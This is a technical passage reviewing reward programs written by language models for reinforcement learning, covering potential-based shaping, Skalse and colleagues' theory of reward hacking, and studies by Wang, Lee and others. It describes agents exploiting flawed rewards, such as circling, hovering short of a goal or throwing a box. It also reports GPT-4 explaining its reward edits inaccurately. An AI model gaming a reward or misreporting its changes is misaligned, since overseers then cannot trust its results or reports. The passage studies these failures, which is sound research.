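The key bonus and the later deductions cancel exactly after discounting. In the level with the open door, the detour by way of the key takes 20 steps, and the agent picks up the key at step 5. Discounted to the start, the pick-up adds 0.1883, the small deductions subtract 0.0247 in total, and the last deduction subtracts 0.1636. The detour is therefore worth only the 0.818 for reaching the goal, and the direct route, at 0.904, is better again. With the plain bonus, the detour was worth 1.008, more than the direct route.

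The reward for the key helps because it comes long before the agent has ever seen the goal. Later deductions cancel the whole reward, so the key has no value in itself.

Wang and colleagues compare one-time bonuses with potential-based shaping. They add a flag to the state for each milestone, such as having picked up the key, and define the potential as the sum of the bonuses for the milestones reached so far. A one-time bonus then matches the change in potential if we ignore the discount factor. They call the match approximate and don't claim that it guarantees the same optimal policy, partly because language models also write terms that don't fit the pattern, such as penalties for making no progress.

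Most of the discrepancy comes from the final deduction, which Grześ's condition on endings requires. In the example above, it accounts for 0.1636 of the missing deductions, while discounting accounts for only 0.0247. Without discounting (γ = 1), a plain bonus would still leave the agent 0.2 better off in every episode in which it picked up the key.

A one-time bonus of 0.2 can still do only limited damage. It adds between 0 and 0.2 to the return of any policy, so a policy that is optimal with the bonus can fall at most 0.2 short of the best return achievable without it. In the open-door level it falls 0.086 short. The dense version also adds 0.4 for the door, which raises the limit to 0.6, a large loss when the goal is worth 1. For the forward-step bonus, the limit is 0.02/0.01 = 2, which is more than the goal is worth and so gives no protection.

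On ordinary levels with a locked door, a one-time key bonus does even less harm than this limit suggests. Every successful route includes picking up the key, so the bonus can only affect when the agent does so. Getting the key one step sooner raises the return by about 0.002, whereas reaching the goal one step later lowers it by about 0.008 on a 20-step route. The agent would take a longer route only if it led to the key at least four or five steps sooner.

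### Testing the usual terms

The same two checks apply to the other terms that language models tend to write. The first is whether the term has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with a potential of zero at the end of the episode. The second, needed only if the term fails the first, is how much reward an agent could collect from it without doing the task.

Distance terms usually fail the first check. For example, the Lift Cube program's term for the gripper's distance from the cube gives the agent the value of a potential at every step. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, contrast such direct terms with the potential-based form, which rewards only an improvement in the potential. When the gripper hovers right next to the cube, the direct term gives the agent nearly 1 per step for as long as it stays, while the potential-based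 version gives it about 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 per step, a small penalty.

Whether hovering is the best policy depends on how episodes end. Text2Reward's Lift Cube program with a success bonus gives a robot about 2.24 per step for gripping the cube without lifting it, and at most 8 per step for succeeding. If the episode continues after success, the robot can collect the higher reward at every step, so it should lift the cube. If the simulator instead ended the episode at the first success, the robot would get at most 8, once, and four more steps of holding the cube without lifting it would be worth more. With 100 steps left and γ = 0.99, holding it would be worth about 142. The simulator normally sets the rule for ending an episode, so here too the reward program alone doesn't determine which behaviour is best.

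Some distance terms reward progress, like the dense DoorKey program's additions and deductions of about 0.01 per step. These terms are nearly potential-based. Discounting makes each gain slightly larger than the loss that follows it, but an agent that steps back and forth between two squares forever still gains only about 0.005 in total. But the program must handle changes of target correctly. If the target switches from the key to the door when the agent picks up the key, and back when it drops the key, the agent might be able to approach each of them in turn and earn the reward for progress many times.

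Penalties on effort fail for a different reason. Potential-based shaping depends only on the states before and after an action, but a penalty on the size of an action can differ between two actions that lead to the same state. Such a penalty also makes doing nothing more attractive. Suppose every action in DoorKey except staying idle carries a penalty of 0.05, and the goal gives a reward of 1 and takes 20 steps to reach. After discounting, the penalties total over 0.9 and the goal reward is only 0.818, so the best policy is to stay idle. A smaller penalty would leave reaching the goal as the best policy but could still slow learning, because the penalty is the only feedback the agent gets until it first reaches the goal.

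If the designer wants gentle movements, a penalty on effort is part of the intended objective and should change the optimal policy. The test only identifies which terms can change the optimal policy, not whether the change is wanted.

A constant survival bonus of c per step is potential-based, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, as long as nothing ends the episode. If some episodes can end sooner than others, the potential must be zero at the end, and this constant is not. The agent then gains from avoiding a fall, but also from avoiding success if success ends the episode. A constant penalty per step instead encourages the agent to finish quickly, or to fail quickly if finishing is too hard.

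The humanoid program that GPT-4 revised during Eureka's search shows how much the effect of a survival bonus can depend on scale. This comparison assumes that a fall ends the episode, that γ is 0.99, and that the robot can either stand still or run at 5 metres per second. It leaves out the small energy penalty. The early version gave about 152 per step for running and 4.3 for standing upright, so running was better unless the robot had more than about a 35% chance of falling at each step. After GPT-4 changed the temperatures, running earned about 3.8 and standing 2.1, so standing still was better if the chance of a fall was above roughly 0.8% per step. The robot evidently ran steadily enough for running to remain the better choice, since its fitness score went up after the change. But the revised program gives a robot on slippery ground much more reason to stop running.

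A reward program can include several potential-based terms, with any weights, without changing which policies are optimal, because a weighted sum of potentials is also a potential. The weights may still affect how fast the agent learns. Adding a single term of another kind removes this guarantee for the whole program, and that term's weight can then affect which policies are optimal.

Writing a useful potential is not very hard, either. Klassen describes one that Ng and colleagues tried on a grid where the agent had to visit four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. It estimated how many more steps the agent needed, based on the number of flags already collected and the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the best return achievable from each state, but people who need shaping don't have that function.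 A rough estimate is still safe, because a bad potential can mislead an agent during learning but can't change which policy is best.

### When one reward can stand in for another

The theorem of Ng and colleagues concerns the best policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask for more: when can improving a policy according to one reward never make it worse according to another? They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

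J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. Two cases are easy. Rewards that rank all policies identically are unhackable, and so is any pair in which one reward is trivial, meaning that all policies score the same on it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that there are no other cases on the set of all stationary policies, which may choose actions at random but whose probabilities depend only on the current state. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are close to optimal or close to deterministic. This is because expected return is linear in the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there. We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each reward as a direction in which returns increase.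 If two rewards point in different directions, then from a typical point some small move raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. A person wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, a higher-scoring choice of rooms is never worse for the person. But if it counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, even though the person would rather have those two cleaned. The robot can only choose which rooms to clean, so it has just eight policies. For finite sets of policies like this one, they prove that a non-trivial unhackable stand-in for the true reward nearly always exists, though that doesn't mean it is easy to find.

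A reward program with many terms is a stand-in for the intended objective, and its total is the weighted sum of those terms. Potential-based terms add the same constant to every policy's return from a given starting state, so they don't change how policies rank. Any other term will normally shift the direction of the total away from that of the intended objective, and the chance that several such terms cancel out exactly is negligible. Almost every generated program is therefore hackable with respect to the task it is supposed to teach.

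This is true even of the mild key bonus. In the open-door level, under the goal reward alone, an agent that picks up the key and then stops scores 0, while one that ignores the key and reaches the goal by the direct route in one attempt out of ten scores 0.09. Adding a plain key bonus raises the first agent's score to 0.19 and leaves the second's at 0.09. Both agents are far from optimal, but training passes through many poor policies and may get stuck at one of them.

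Nearly every reward program counts as hackable, so the label does little to separate good programs from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if the only reversals involve excellent behaviour that scores badly and that an agent is unlikely to find. The size of a possible reversal is more informative. It is at most 0.2 for a one-time key bonus and up to 2 for the forward-step bonus. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. Their argument applies equally to rewards written in code.

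### New dynamics and frozen policies

The telescoping sum holds along any path and does not depend on the transition probabilities, so adding a potential-based term does not change which policies are optimal, whatever the dynamics. If somebody unlocks the door, makes the floor slippery or moves the goal, the shaped and original rewards still share the same optimal policies in the new conditions. An agent retrained there, or a planner like the one in Language to Rewards that keeps optimizing the same reward, therefore has no lasting incentive to fetch a useless key.

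Designers often train a policy in one set of conditions, freeze it and then use it in others. The theorem on potential-based shaping compares policies by the return they earn under given dynamics, and a policy that was optimal in training may not be optimal when conditions change. If every door in training is locked, a policy that always fetches the key and one that fetches it only for locked doors can both be optimal there, with or without potential-based shaping.

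When two policies are both optimal, shaping can still affect which one an agent learns. For simple learners that keep a table of values, adding a potential-based term is equivalent to starting with different initial values, so it changes the course of learning but not which policies are optimal. The theorem guarantees that both policies remain optimal, but it doesn't determine which one training will find.

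## Errors found in generated reward programs

Arithmetic can show that a reward program favours the wrong behaviour, but not how often language models write such programs or whether agents find the flaw. Wang and colleagues, who reported the DoorKey agent that walked in circles, trained agents on many generated rewards and sorted the failures by cause. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, wrote the rewards as Python functions that add shaping terms to a task's own reward. The researchers trained the agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

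### Programs that work or fail outright

Wang and colleagues used nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated robots. For each MiniGrid task, they did ten training runs of 3,000 episodes, each with a newly written program, and measured success over the last 100 episodes. They compared Haiku's first attempt with a version it had revised up to three times after short trial runs. The table gives average success rates in percent for seven of the tasks. Every method stayed below 1% on the other two.

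| Task | No shaping | First program | Revised program | Human-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 64.3 | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

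Almost no individual run on DoorKey-8×8 ended near the 58.3% average for first programs. The standard deviation was 47.3 percentage points, close to the maximum of about 52 for ten runs with that average, so most runs must have ended close to 0% or 100%. Each run's result depended on the program. When Wang and colleagues trained ten agents on the same program, the standard deviation was 0.3 points, and when they kept the random seed fixed and changed the program, it was 47.5. They also trained agents on every combination of five programs and five seeds, and estimated that the choice of program explained 96% of the variance (95% interval from 66% to 100%).

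On DoorKey-5×5, a smaller board, agents did not need shaping, and Haiku's first programs made them worse on average. In FourRooms, agents trained without shaping did better than those trained with any of the shaped rewards, including the human-written one. Their 3.9-point lead over agents trained with the revised programs could easily be due to chance with ten runs per method, but the 7.3-point lead over those trained with the first programs is less likely to be. Wang and colleagues suspect that the bonuses interfered with exploration. FourRooms has no key to fetch or door to unlock, so it has few intermediate steps worth rewarding.

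### A bonus for keeping the door shut

Wang and colleagues print one program with a small error that can do this much damage. For a run on DoorKey-8×8, Haiku wrote a one-time bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key and another of 0.25 for opening the door. It also added 0.01 for every step on which the agent holds the key and has not yet opened the door, although the prompt included an instruction to give each bonus only once.

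With the discount factor of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues used, an agent that holds the key and never opens the door collects close to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. Opening the door earns 0.25 and ends that income. So an agent that has not yet discovered the goal square loses reward by opening the door, which is the only way to get there. Once the agent knows the way, opening the door is better, but not by much. If the goal is eight steps past the door and gives a reward of 0.94, opening is worth 0.25 + 0.94 × 0.99⁸ = 1.12. (The program also has a penalty for the last fifth of the episode, but it comes so late that discounting nearly erases it.)

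The success rate in the first trial run was 29%. Haiku then removed the bonus for holding the key, and the rate rose to 67% in the second trial. After more changes, it rose to 78% in the third. A policy trained with the final program succeeded 99% of the time.

Wang and colleagues list several improvements in the final version, including code that tracks the agent's progress through each room. In the printed code, that part only stores the furthest column the agent has reached and adds nothing to the reward, so it can't have helped the agent. The other changes could have helped. Haiku raised the door bonus to 0.3 and added a penalty for staying on one square for more than 60 steps. More importantly, an agent can now collect at most 0.5 from the bonuses if it never reaches the goal.

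### The causes of failure in 49 programs

Wang and colleagues call the error in this program "reward flooding", meaning that the rewards given at every step outweigh the reward for the task. In their most striking case, the circling agent reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

To see which errors were common, they read 49 programs and labelled each with its main fault. They found:

- 23 cases of reward flooding;
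- 17 cases in which Haiku had misunderstood the environment or its programming interface, for example by treating the number for "turn left" as a compass direction or by reading a data field that doesn't exist;
- 9 others, which were mixed or unclear, apart from one whose bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

Misunderstandings were the main problem in the MiniGrid tasks, and flooding in the robot tasks.

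These counts can't show what share of all generated programs contain such errors, because Wang and colleagues drew the 49 programs from those already sent to Haiku for revision. A program normally went for revision only if its trial success rate was below 95%. The sample therefore also leaves out any program with a fault that didn't lower the success rate, such as a key bonus that would cause trouble only when the door is open.

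The researchers labeled the programs themselves, and nobody outside the team checked the labels. They had a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, label the same programs independently. When Sonnet chose flooding or misunderstanding, it agreed with the researchers 94% of the time (32 of 34 programs). It found all 17 misunderstandings but only 15 of the 23 cases of flooding (65% recall). Across all categories, it matched the researchers on 35 of 49 programs (71%), including just 3 of the 9 in the last group. The two main categories seem recognizable to another reader, although the line between flooding and a merely untidy reward is blurred.

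More information about the environment didn't always prevent misunderstandings. The programs could normally read short descriptions of events, such as the agent picking up a key. When Wang and colleagues removed these descriptions on KeyCorridor, where the agent has to find a key along a corridor of rooms, the success rate rose from 55.2% to 86.8%, over five runs each. They think messages about irrelevant objects had led Haiku to write rewards that were too specific.

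### Warnings that fire on useful progress

In the revision procedure, a script compares the average reward per episode with the success rate after a trial of 500 episodes. If the reward is above 0.5 and success is below 20%, the script adds a warning of reward hacking, meaning that the agent is collecting reward without doing the task. If the reward is below 0.1 and success is below 10%, it adds a warning that the shaping is too weak. Haiku then receives the old program, the two figures, any warnings, and a fixed list of common errors to avoid.

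The rule for reward hacking can also flag an agent that is learning well. The final DoorKey program above gives bonuses of 0.2 for fetching the key and 0.3 for opening the door. An agent that always does both, but so far reaches the goal in only one episode out of ten, earns about 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.59 per episode. That is enough to trigger the warning, and Haiku may then remove bonuses that were working.

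When Wang and colleagues switched this rule off, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, while success on DoorKey-8×8 hardly changed (93% and 95%). They conclude that the rule was producing false alarms. The evidence is weak because each setting had only three runs. It is especially weak for KeyCorridor, where repeats of the standard procedure averaged 87%, 71%, 55%, 53% and 40%, so a change of 29 points could be mostly luck.

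The false alarms are much clearer in the two locomotion tasks, where a simulated body must run or hop forward. These tasks have no yes-or-no test of success, so the script recorded a success rate of zero every time, while returns were around 2,000. The warning therefore appeared in every round, and Haiku kept deleting useful terms in response. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checks whether returns are rising or falling. This stopped the false alarms but brought no reliable gain. On the hopping task, an agent trained on the simulator's own reward for the same total number of episodes scored 882, compared with 525 for the original revision procedure.

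Much of the benefit of revision seems to come from the list of common errors rather than the warnings. Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with parts of the feedback missing:

| What Haiku received besides the old program | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and success figures only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Figures and the list of common errors | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Figures, the list and the warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

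Of these steps, only the list produced a statistically clear gain, and only on KeyCorridor. The warnings may also help, but ten runs are too few to tell. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the list would work just as well in the first prompt, which would save the trial runs.

A cruder method also did well. Haiku wrote three programs independently, each was given a short trial, and the best was used for full training. This achieved 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor, neither statistically significantly different from revision. Training longer on the first program did not improve DoorKey-8×8 (57.9%) but raised KeyCorridor to 54.8%. So longer training usually does not make up for a bad reward program on DoorKey, and the effective remedy is to replace it.

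The main results depend on one small language model and one learning algorithm. In a side experiment, the first programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 were also unreliable, but three runs per model were too few to show which models make fewer errors.

### Delivering the package by throwing it

The failures that Wang and colleagues studied are easy to notice because the success rate falls. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) looked at policies that succeed by the wrong means. They had GPT-5, a stronger model from OpenAI, write reward programs for 16 simulated tasks. Twelve tasks, from ManiSkill, involve a robot arm at a table, and four, from HumanoidBench, involve a whole humanoid robot. Their baseline was Eureka, the system that searches over whole reward programs, reimplemented with GPT-5 and the same computing budget.

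In one humanoid task, the robot has to walk to a large box, stand behind it, keep in contact with it and push it smoothly to a target. Eureka's reward produced a policy that kicked or threw the box there.

The benchmark counted this as success. Its check, which Lee and colleagues reproduce, measures only the horizontal distance between the box and the target and returns "success" if that is under 10 centimetres. It doesn't test for contact, speed, the robot's posture or whether the box is on the floor, so a box in flight over the target would pass. GPT-5 had the full instruction when it wrote the reward, but the numbers it got back after training didn't distinguish a throw from a push.

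Lee and colleagues' own system, Reward Design Agent, adds video to the search. It works as follows.

1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks. The box task has seven, such as placing both hands on the rear of the box.
2. It writes several reward programs, with terms that correspond to the subtasks, and the system trains a policy on each.
3. GPT-5 looks at images from recordings of each policy, together with the values of the reward terms. It scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score.
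4. The system keeps the program whose policy has the highest average score.
5. GPT-5 rewrites a subtask if its wording allowed the wrong behaviour, then revises the reward program to fix the faults it found.

In the first round of the box task, the robot leaned its upper body against the box and pushed it. GPT-5 scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and noted that the reward for moving the box had outweighed the reward for touching it with both hands. It then multiplied the reward for forward motion by the contact score of whichever hand had less contact. After this change, a robot that pushed with its torso or only one hand earned little or no reward for moving the box.

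To compare the systems, Lee and colleagues recorded five videos of each trained policy and had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate how well the policy followed the instruction in each one. They call the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, the alignment rate. The table also includes human-written dense rewards and a sparse reward given only for success.

| Reward | Arm tasks: alignment | Arm tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: alignment | Humanoid tasks: success |
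|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human-written, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sparse | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The two automatic systems score similarly on both success and alignment in the arm tasks. In the humanoid tasks, Eureka has a higher success rate but a much lower alignment score, so choosing by success rate would favor Eureka even though its humanoid throws the package.

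In the box task, policies from Reward Design Agent reached a 100% success rate within the first two rounds of the search, when their alignment was only 0.30, about the same as Eureka's 0.28. Alignment rose to 0.68 by the end of the search. The success rate could not have guided any of that improvement because it was already at its maximum. In a test on two tasks, the box and a charger that an arm has to plug in, adding the analysis of recordings to a version of Eureka raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82.

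The alignment figures should be treated with caution. Reward Design Agent selects programs using a language model's assessment of the recordings, and the final measure is another language model's assessment of similar recordings, so the comparison favours it over Eureka. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge to limit the bias of having GPT-5 rate its own work, but the two models come from the same company and may miss the same errors. They report no human ratings as a check. The scale is also unclear. According to the paper, the figures are ratings from 1 to 5 divided by 5, which can't be below 0.2, yet several are. Still, the throwing is visible in the published images and violates the instruction however it is interpreted, so the main finding doesn't depend on the judge's ratings.

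### An error that the recordings did not reveal

Lee and colleagues also print GPT-5's first program for the box task, which has a flaw they don't mention in their video analysis. Its eleven shaping terms, which reward things like standing upright, being behind the box and having the box near the target, can add up to 1.10 per step. Success gives a bonus of 8 but ends the episode. With the discount factor of 0.98 that they used for the humanoid, a constant reward of r per step adds up to at most r/(1 − 0.98) = 50r. The robot can therefore get more total reward by stopping just short of the target than by finishing, if it receives more than about 0.16 per step there. At half the maximum shaping reward, stopping there gives a total of about 27, compared with 8 for finishing.

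The example recording for this program fits that calculation. The robot pushed the box almost to the target, then stayed pressed against the stationary box until time ran out. GPT-5 attributed this to imprecise placement. The reward terms in its analysis have different names from those in the printed program, so the recording may belong to another first-round candidate, and imprecise placement may well be the right explanation. Policies from the next round delivered the box reliably, so the flaw either disappeared or didn't stop them. But a video of a robot that can't finish the task looks much like a video of one that earns more reward by not finishing, and distinguishing them requires checking the weights and the discount factor.

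GPT-5 did make that diagnosis for the charger. The arm carried the charger to the socket and hovered in front of it for the rest of the episode. GPT-5 identified the problem here from the values of the reward terms, which it received along with the images. The terms for position and angle had levelled off in front of the socket, so pushing the plug in brought almost no extra reward until the moment of success. GPT-5's revised program included a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre.

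Shaping terms for different stages of a task can also work against each other. In a basketball task, a humanoid robot has to catch a ball and throw it into the basket. Lee and colleagues consistently found that the rewards for catching discouraged the robot from throwing. Their system did not solve this, and they suggest giving the policy an explicit signal for which subtask it is on.

### Student results on sliding and lifting

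For a Stanford reinforcement learning course, two students had GPT-4o write rewards for a simulated robot arm that either picks up and places an object or slides a puck to a target. They compared a reward from a single prompt with one from a Eureka-style search. Besides success, they measured the correlation between an episode's total reward and its success, the share of steps where the action was too large (an action violation), and the share where the action changed abruptly (a jerk violation). The project is weak evidence because it covers only two tasks, reports no repeated training runs and has not been peer reviewed.

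They also tried three remedies. The first penalized the policy for departing from a reference policy trained on the sparse reward. The second had GPT-4o write three reward programs and used the lowest of their outputs at each step. The third subtracted penalties for large or jerky actions and for mishandling the object.

| Method | Lifting: success | Lifting: correlation | Lifting: jerk | Sliding: success | Sliding: correlation | Sliding: jerk |
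|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 37% | 0.88 | 31.8% | 14% | 0.28 | 8.8% |
| Eureka-style search | 52% | 0.96 | 24.4% | 64% | 0.87 | 14.3% |
| Reference policy | 93% | 0.72 | 57.5% | 58% | 0.87 | 9.9% |
| Lowest of three rewards | 4% | 0.97 | 0.0% | 52% | 0.79 | 9.5% |
| Physical penalties | 3% | 0.99 | 0.1% | 62% | 0.82 | 4.8% |

The single-prompt reward for sliding was the negative distance to the target plus a small penalty on the action, with no bonus for success. The search raised its correlation with success from 0.28 to 0.87 and the success rate from 14% to 64%. Action violations fell from 15.6% to 11.9%, but jerk violations rose from 8.8% to 14.3%. If the designer also wants smooth movement, the refined reward is better on one part of the objective and worse on another, and neither the success rate nor the correlation shows the increase in jerk.

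A low correlation isn't proof of a bad reward, because the target's position varies between episodes and the total of all the distances depends partly on how far away the target was. On the lifting task, two of the remedies had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 but success rates of 4% and 3%, so a high correlation doesn't mean that a reward is useful either. Those rewards ranked the rare successes above the failures, but agents could hardly learn from them.

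None of the remedies worked well on both tasks. Physical penalties made sliding smoother and barely reduced its success rate, but with the same penalties the arm almost never lifted and placed the object. The reference policy gave by far the highest success rate on lifting, but more than twice as many jerk violations as the Eureka-style search. The strength of each remedy also mattered greatly. When the students made the penalty for leaving the reference policy ten times stronger, success fell from 93% to 17% on lifting and from 58% to 6% on sliding.

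### Why these failures count as misspecification

The agents in all three projects failed under the conditions they had trained in. Wang and colleagues measured success during training, and the other two groups tested their policies in the simulated tasks used for training, with the usual random variation in starting positions. The circling agent earned a high reward while it failed, which indicates a misspecified reward under the test of Langosco and colleagues. For the thrown package, the clearest fault is in the success check, which let Eureka keep a reward that trained the robot to throw.

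A test of goal misgeneralization would need policies that do the task properly in training. The DoorKey agents that succeeded 97.6% of the time would be good candidates. Their rewards typically included bonuses for the key and the door, and every level they trained on had a locked door. An experimenter could put them in levels where the door is already open and see whether they still go for the key.

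## Whether reward code is easier to audit than a learned reward model

Researchers who have language models write rewards often present readability as a benefit. Ma and colleagues describe Eureka's rewards as "white-box" code, in contrast to the black-box rewards that other methods infer from demonstrations. Lee and colleagues also call reward code interpretable. But calling a reward auditable can mean any of four things:

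1. People can read the reward.
2. Reading it shows what it rewards.
3. Knowing what it rewards shows what an optimal agent would do.
4. Knowing what an optimal agent would do shows what the trained agent will do.

Reward code is easier to read than a neural network, and reading it helps show what it rewards. The advantage is smaller for predicting what an agent will do, because an optimal agent's behaviour also depends on the environment, and a trained agent's behaviour depends on its training as well.

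### Reading and repairing a reward

A generated reward program usually fits on a page and names each term. A learned reward model consists of numerical weights, often a great many, with no individual meaning that a person could look up. Generated code can also be easier to read than human code. Ma and colleagues note that experts often write rewards in a less interpretable style than GPT-4 does, and they removed surplus variables from the experts' programs before giving them to GPT-4.

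People can also compare two versions of a program and repair a single line. When a person gave GPT-4 feedback on how the simulated humanoid ran, GPT-4 added a penalty for carrying the torso too low, then left it out of the next program without mentioning this in its explanation. The person noticed and asked for it back. The new program had also lost a reward for torso height, which the person didn't mention. A learned reward model has no such line to restore, and correcting one usually means collecting more data and training it again. Lee and colleagues list the difficulty of correcting learned rewards as one of their drawbacks.

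An auditor who wants to know what a particular policy was rewarded for needs to read only the program that trained it, even if Eureka wrote hundreds of programs for the task. Ma and colleagues present the best program for each task on the project's website. Auditing the search is harder, because an auditor would have to read the discarded versions to find out whether GPT-4 dropped a useful safety term.

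Some reward programs are only partly readable. Lee and colleagues mention a system that builds on Eureka and adds a reward based on CLIP, a neural network that rates how well an image matches a text. A reader of such a program can see the call to the network and the weight on its output, but can't tell from the code which images the network will score highly.

### Names that don't match the formulas

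Ma and colleagues print one program in the main part of their paper to show how GPT-4 improves a reward. The program is for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. Its final version computes

total = 0.5 × rotation reward + 0.3 × distance reward − 0.2 × angular velocity penalty

Two of the three formulas in this code don't do what their names suggest. The names describe a reward for turning the object to the target, a reward for keeping a fingertip close to it, and a penalty for fast spinning. Ma and colleagues don't discuss these faults. This analysis is original, and anyone can check it against the printed code.

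The penalty is zero up to a spinning speed ω of 0.5 (presumably in radians per second). Above that, it is

penalty = exp(−5(ω − 0.5))

The faster the object spins, the more negative the exponent becomes, so the penalty gets smaller:

| Speed | Deduction per step, after weighting |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 |
| Just above 0.5 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 0.121 |
| 1.0 | 0.016 |
| 1.5 | 0.001 |

An agent that spins the object at a speed of 0.6 can escape the penalty by slowing down or by speeding up, and speeding up also gets the object to the target sooner. GPT-4 probably reused a pattern that works for rewards, such as the distance reward exp(−10d), which is largest when the distance d is zero. A penalty should be smallest when the violation is zero and increase with the size of the violation.

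The program's first version had a simpler error of the same kind. Its "distance reward" was the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and the program added it to the total, so the reward increased as the hand moved away from the object. GPT-4's revision fixed this.

The rotation reward has a less obvious fault, which is that it can be almost zero when the object is in exactly the right orientation. The simulator represents an orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers, and the quaternions q and −q represent the same orientation. The program multiplies each of the object's four numbers by the target's corresponding number and adds the products to get x, which is 1 if the two quaternions are identical and −1 if one is the negative of the other. The reward, exp(−30·|x − 1|/2), is 1 in the first case and about 10⁻¹³ in the second. How often the second case occurs depends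 on how the simulator chooses between q and −q, which the reward program doesn't show. A human-written reward in the same paper avoids the problem with a formula that gives the same angle for q and −q.

Both faults also appear in an appendix, in a program that Ma and colleagues describe as unmodified, so they are not mistakes made in preparing the example. In that program, the penalty starts at a speed of 5 and is almost zero by 5.5. The fitness score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after GPT-4 added the penalty, possibly because a penalty that applies in such a narrow range has little effect.

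GPT-4's explanations are no more reliable than its variable names. It describes that term as a penalty for large angular velocities. It also writes that a named temperature variable scales the rotation reward, but the formula uses a hard-coded 20 instead, so changing the variable would do nothing.

In another example, GPT-4 revised a human-written reward for passing an object from one hand to another. The original reward was exp(−10d − 0.2θ), where d is the object's distance from its target and θ is the error in its orientation. GPT-4 wrote that it would leave the distance term unchanged and make the reward more sensitive to rotation. The new reward works out to exp(−12.5d − 0.1θ), which is more sensitive to distance and half as sensitive to rotation. The success rate rose from 33% to 64%. The fitness function for this task tests only distance, so the revision may have worked because the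 code did the opposite of what GPT-4 described.

Sometimes a reader can understand the formula but still has to find out what its inputs are. In the experiment with human feedback, GPT-4 wrote a penalty for having both feet off the ground. The penalty counts how many of entries 54 and 55 in the robot's observation are zero. Counting through the code that builds this list of 108 numbers shows that the two entries are forces in two of the robot's joints. The force sensor readings are entries 75 to 86. The formula also adds up the count over all the robots that train in parallel, so every robot gets the same penalty. The person who spotted the missing torso penalty mentioned neither error in four comments, and most viewers still preferred the final policy's running style.

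This kind of checking takes longer as the number of variables grows. *Text2Touch* (2025), which has language models write rewards for a robot hand with touch sensors, describes prompts that cover more than 70 environment variables. Many such variables are privileged, meaning that their exact values are available in the simulator but a real robot would have to estimate them. If a reward term uses the true distance to a cube, someone reading the code can tell what it rewards in the simulator. If the term instead used a camera-based estimate of the cube's position, a robot could also earn reward by making the estimate wrong.

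Still, arithmetic and counting were enough to find all of these errors, without any simulation. A reader can't check a neural network's weights in any similar way, so code has an advantage. The advantage is partial because the reader has to do the calculations and can't rely on names, comments or explanations.

### From the reward to the best behaviour

A reader can correctly understand what a program rewards and still not know the optimal policy. Before GPT-4 added the angular velocity penalty, the program in the appendix had only a rotation reward, exp(−20·|x − 1|/2), where x is the cosine of half the angle between the object and its target (if the signs of the quaternions match). The simulator counts a success when the angle falls below 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, and then sets a new target.

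An object held at 0.12 radians from the target earns about 0.98 per step. If the hand turns the object a little further, it succeeds and gets a new target, which is usually far away. At 120 degrees from the target, the reward is below 0.01. So unless something outside the program adds a bonus for success, the best policy for a target with a matching sign is to hold the object just short of it until the episode ends.

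The reward program contains no sign of this. The calculation requires knowing how close counts as success in the simulator and what happens afterwards. Other cases, such as the forward-step bonus in DoorKey, also require the discount factor. Auditing a learned reward model requires the same information, so code makes only the reward's part of the calculation easier.

Publications often leave out such facts. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, summarizes a review of reward functions for autonomous driving that he and several colleagues published in 2023. The reviewers examined ten papers in full detail, and nine left out details of the problem that the reviewers could learn only by writing to the authors.

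Knox recommends designing rewards so that the return has a plain meaning. If the agent gets −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, and there is no discounting, its return is minus the number of steps it takes. If it gets 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, its expected return is the probability of winning. A reader can tell what the agent is supposed to maximize without analysing any weights. The return from a sum of six shaping terms with different temperatures has no comparable meaning.

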